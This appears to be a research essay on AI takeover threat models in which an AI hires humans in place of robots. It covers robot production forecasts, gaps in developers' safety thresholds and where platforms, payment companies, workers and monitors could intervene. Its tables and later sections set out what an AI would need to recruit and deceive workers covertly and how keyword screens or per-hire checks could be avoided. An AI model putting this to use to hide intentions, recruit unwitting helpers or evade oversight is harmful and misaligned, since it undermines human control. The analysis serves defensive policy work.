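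Robot production is growing quickly from a small base, but estimates vary. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives estimates for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 humanoid robots worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The same article describes manufacturers putting robots to work on trial factory lines. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a figure of nearly 25,000 from the market researcher IDC, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000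 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

Lee told Cotra that a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, robot shipments in 2026 count against his median estimate of 50 years. But he also wanted to see cost and repairability improve, and shipment figures don't measure either.

The research firm Berg Insight forecasts shipments of 26 million humanoids a year by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). If the world makes 60,000 in 2026, which is within the range the counts suggest, production would have to grow by about 54% a year to reach that level by 2040. The table compares this growth rate with faster ones and assumes that no robot wears out.

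| Growth in yearly production | Ten million robots built by | 100 million built by |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 2036 | 2041 |
| Doubling | 2033 | 2036 |
| Quadrupling | 2030 | 2032 |

Quadrupling is close to the recent pace, but few industries could sustain it for long. Durability also matters a lot. If production doubled every year but each robot lasted only a week, there wouldn't be ten million working robots until about 2040, seven years later than in the table. Even ten million durable robots couldn't replace ten million people if they could only sort phones on a conveyor belt.

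### How faster research could shrink the gap

Faster AI research could shorten the period when an AI needs human helpers by improving the software that controls robots. Cotra expects the AIs produced by fully automated research to learn new skills from far less data than today's models need, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. After that, she thinks, the remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines. If she is right that software is the bottleneck, an update could make thousands of existing robots more useful overnight, though it couldn't fix worn-out parts like Lee's elbow motor.

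Physical work would probably speed up less than research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that Anthropic's researchers may have to work about ten times as fast to double the company's overall progress, partly because they still need computing power to test their ideas. In her simplest model, computing power and researchers' labor matter equally, so research speeds up by the square root of the increase in labor, and ten times the labor would make research about 3.2 times as fast.

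Robotics may depend more on physical tests, since someone has to build a new robot hand and use it until it breaks. If labor had half as much weight in robotics, ten times the labor would make progress only 1.8 times as fast. In the invented case where robots come last, the eight-year gap between planning in 2030 and robots in 2038 would then shrink to about four and a half years, compared with two and a half under Cotra's equal weights. Both figures assume that the speed-up begins in 2030 and that factories keep pace with the designs, which they might not.

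Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AIs will be able to control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Those robots would still be far from able to wire a server site or repair a power line.

Faster research could also widen the gap if it mostly improved planning. If AI could plan a takeover by 2027 and robots still took until 2038, human labor might make a takeover possible for 11 years instead of eight. A pause in AI research would narrow the gap if manufacturers kept making robots and learning how to make them last. An AI that learned to plan a takeover only after the pause would need human helpers less, but people would have had more time to prepare.

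## Which capability thresholds matter if people help

If an AI can hire people before good robots exist, waiting for it to master robotics would give a late warning. Developers test their models for capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they expect new risks or require new safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold because of the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that the model Astra might have reached a cybersecurity threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a policy research institute, notes that developers' safety frameworks have also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

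The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) represent "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm by a particular path. The substitution claim implies that this set is smaller than it looks, because people could supply some of the capabilities.

### The revised list

| Capability | Importance if people help | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Lower | Workers can carry, wire and repair things |
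| Inventing weapons | Lower | An AI could use an existing army or government |
| Superhuman persuasion | Lower | Wages and ordinary lies are enough for many jobs |
| Hacking | About the same | Employees can provide access, but the useful ones are hard to recruit |
| Long-term planning | Higher | The AI has to plan around delays, mistakes and departures |
| Earning money | Higher | Helpers and suppliers expect payment |
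| Recruiting | Higher | The AI has to find people who are willing and competent |
| Dividing and supervising work | Higher | Workers who don't know the purpose can't correct the plan |
| Concealment | Higher | Every helper is a possible witness |

Planning matters on any route to takeover, but once people can do the physical work, planning is more likely to be the last capability an AI lacks. Robotics still determines when an AI could survive without humans. Persuasion still matters for capturing a government, because a general is unlikely to hand over an army for ordinary pay.

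Concealment takes two different skills. An AI inside a company has to hide its intentions from software that may read its reasoning and record its actions. An AI with hired workers also has to judge what each of them has noticed and keep the stories it tells them consistent. Mythos 5 was poor at this kind of judgment in July 2026, when it repeatedly concluded that a real maintainer was a simulated character.

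Most of the capabilities that matter more when people help are ordinary management skills, such as running projects and supervising staff. Companies want AIs to have these skills, so they are harder to treat as warning signs than the ability to design a pathogen.

### What developers measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15 of that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on May 28, 2026, adds levels for loss of control and explains how the company complies with new laws. At its release, OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. Google published the current version of its framework on April 17, 2026.

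| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI, both frameworks | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological, with nuclear and radiological under study | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Hacking | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No separate threshold | Under study, with no levels yet | Exploratory |
| Autonomy and stealth | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Mostly exploratory levels | Yes, at a lower level of risk than its main thresholds |
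| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organizing people | No | No | No |

All three companies treat automated AI research as a major threshold. An AI would reach Anthropic's version by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or by helping to double the pace of AI progress. This threshold is most useful if superior technology makes helpers almost unnecessary, because an AI would get that technology through automated research. Crossing it would also give some warning of a takeover with helpers, since an AI that can run a research program can presumably plan other long projects.

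The weapons thresholds already account for human labor. Anthropic asks whether an AI could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Active Site's laboratory trial addressed a similar question. In these cases the AI helps a person pursue that person's goal, whereas an AI attempting a takeover would be pursuing its own goal and might tell its workers a false one.

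OpenAI's wording leaves a more specific gap. A model can reach OpenAI's highest biological threshold by using tools and equipment to make a biological threat "without human intervention". An AI that hired two technicians to operate the equipment might not meet this condition, even if it made every decision and they didn't know what they were making. A model can also reach the threshold by helping an expert develop a dangerous new biological agent, but this may not apply either, because the technicians needn't be experts.

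An AI could more realistically do without human help in hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the highest cybersecurity threshold. With suitable tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An AI like this would have less need for employees to let it into computer systems. Physical and legal work could then be the bottleneck, so it would be more useful to know how well the AI can get people to do that work.

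Tests of manipulation would miss much of a model's ability to recruit people. Google's exploratory threshold for manipulation is whether a model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Getting the stranger in Porto to walk in circles for €9 didn't require changing their beliefs. A model could therefore score poorly on manipulation and still hire people for simple jobs, though one that reached the threshold would probably be a formidable recruiter.

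The autonomy thresholds come closer to covering takeover with human help. Anthropic's threshold applies to AIs that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This describes Agent-4 in *AI 2027* better than it describes an escaped AI that hires strangers. Google's stealth threshold concerns whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

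Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. The argument is part of an assessment of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, so it probably applies more to hiding from a developer than to deceiving a helper such as an electrician.

OpenAI comes closest to having a threshold for organizing people. Its highest level for loss of control includes, as an example, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which could involve hiring people. The older framework also lists "long-range autonomy" as an area for further research, and defines it to include successful social engineering when a plan requires it. But a model that can trick an employee into revealing a password might not be able to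 manage people for a week.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence for policymakers and doesn't set thresholds for developers to apply. Its list of abilities relevant to loss of control includes delegating tasks. But delegation to people should be considered separately, because people, unlike copies of the same model, might demand more pay or go to the police.

### How testing an AI alone can mislead

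Google treats a model that has reached none of Google's capability thresholds as an acceptable risk for further development and release, reasoning that such a model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to serious harm. That conclusion could be wrong if people could supply the capabilities the model lacks.

In a hypothetical test, a model has to get a computer running in a rented office and keep it online for a week. The model can order the computer, install the software remotely and fix problems as they come up, and it does each of these three jobs correctly 95% of the time. It can't collect the office key or plug the computer in, so it always fails when working alone.

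Now suppose the testers let the model hire one person for those two errands. If each errand succeeds 80% of the time, including the work of finding and directing the person, the project's success rate is 0.95³ × 0.8², or 55%. If a later model succeeds at 99% of the online jobs and 95% of the errands, it completes 88% of projects with a helper but still none without one. A developer who tested the models only on their own would miss both the ability and the improvement.

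| Model | Working alone | With one hired person |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0% | 55% |
| Later | 0% | 88% |

Counting the steps a model can complete would be more informative than a score of zero, but both models would still get three out of five. The developer would also have to ask whether it is hard to pay someone to do the missing steps. A stranger can plug in a computer for $25, but a step that requires a chip engineer is a much more serious obstacle.

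Google already tries to test models with the software, computing power and "other augmentations" that people are likely to add to them, and a hired worker could be one of these augmentations. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is sensible, but the company can't determine from a lower bound whether the true figure for this project is 5% or 88%.

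A test with helpers can overstate an AI's capability if the person does some of the AI's thinking. In GPT-4's TaskRabbit test, a researcher had to remind the model that its worker could solve another puzzle. Testers could run the same project once with an ordinary worker and again with someone who follows instructions literally and volunteers nothing. The difference in results would show how much the model relied on the worker's common sense.

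Workers in a lawful test have little reason to refuse or report anything, so a high score would show only that a model can organize people who cooperate.

### Whether organizing people needs its own threshold

The main argument against a new threshold for organizing people is that this is largely a general skill. An AI that can divide up a software project, notice delays and revise its plan can probably do some of the same things with human workers. If the same improvements in memory and planning produce both abilities, a separate test may add little to the tests for autonomy and research.

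Existing thresholds might also give an earlier warning. Andon Labs' AI managers forgot orders and attendance rules even though AIs were already very good at programming. If AIs remain worse at management than at technical work, a model will reach the thresholds for hacking and research first, so the developer should already have strict safeguards by the time the model becomes good at running a crew.

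A threshold for organizing people would also be hard to define. OpenAI gives a capability its closest scrutiny only if it meets five conditions, including that the company can measure it and that it makes a severe harm newly possible. The harm may not count as new, because people have always organized other people to do harm, although no AI could do so in 2021, the year OpenAI suggests for comparison. Measurement is probably the bigger obstacle. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. A test of organizing people would be even harder to interpret, because the results would depend on the moods and schedules of hired strangers.

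These are good reasons not to halt a model's release just because it can manage a shop, but weaker reasons not to measure that skill. Safeguards for automated research mostly protect the model from theft and monitor what it does inside the company. An AI that is good at hiring people might need other precautions, such as spending limits or human approval of each job it posts. A separate test is useful if it would trigger safeguards that the other thresholds don't, or if AI's ability to manage people improves faster than expected.

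No test of a model can measure how many people are needed to keep AI running. That number could fall because a chip factory installed new machines, even if no AI had improved. Cotra's proposed study of the production chain would therefore add information that developers' frameworks can't provide.

Governments are better placed than AI companies to do the study because they already survey employers and can require power companies and chipmakers to answer. But a high headcount would not be enough reason to relax other safeguards, because an AI might seize control while it still depended on millions of people.

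### Where people could stop an attempt

An AI that needs people gives defenders chances to stop it that an AI with its own robots would not. It has to contact strangers, send them money and tell them what to do, and others can watch for each of these. Even weak checks can be useful if the AI has to keep passing them. Suppose that on each hire, a payment company, a hiring platform and the worker each have an independent 5% chance of noticing something wrong and getting someone to act. The AI would get through one hire 86% of the time but through ten only 21% of the time.

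But the checks may not be independent. An AI that found a careless platform could use it for all ten hires. The AI would also face far fewer checks if it signed a single contract with a construction firm instead of hiring the workers one by one.

Hiring platforms could start by labeling listings that come through software. On RentAHuman, the server assigns each account an identifier that shows whether its owner connected through software or the ordinary website, and Mehta and Deshkumar argue that posters can't choose it themselves. The site could therefore have warned workers when a listing came through software, but it didn't. Such a warning would miss an AI that used the website through a browser, and it would unnecessarily flag listings from some careful human customers.

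Platforms could also screen the listings themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar found only one false alarm with their seven keyword rules, but they wrote the rules after sorting the same 303 listings by hand. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, especially against an AI that could reword a request until it passed. At the reported rate of about one false alarm per 250 harmless listings, a site with a million harmless listings would have to investigate about 4,000 of them. That is manageable, but screeners would find nothing suspicious in a listing for an errand such as delivering a sealed box.

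Payment companies could notice a pattern that no single platform can see, such as a new firm paying many unrelated people in different cities. Many honest firms do the same, so the pattern justifies asking who runs the business but not freezing its account. If an AI runs it, a human front would have to answer and might do so poorly.

Workers may be best placed to notice when a job is odd, but they need a reason to report it. The man who ran away from the arson in London seems not to have told anyone. Krook's proposal to hold workers liable for commonly known risks could discourage a worker who became suspicious halfway through a job from going to the police. Protecting people who report early would reduce this problem, and a platform could keep paying them while it investigates so that they don't lose a day's wages.

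AI companies can look for a model's attempts to recruit people before any worker hears about the job. OpenAI's new monitoring examines its models' reasoning and actions during training and testing with tools, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. The system looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. An advertisement for someone to collect a parcel wouldn't clearly fall under any of these, so OpenAI might have to add unapproved hiring to the list.

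This monitoring works only while the AI runs on computers that its developer watches. Payment companies, platforms and workers could still catch an escaped copy, but they would be little help against an AI like Agent-5, whose helpers work openly for the government. In that case, the officials who approve the AI's plans are best placed to stop it.
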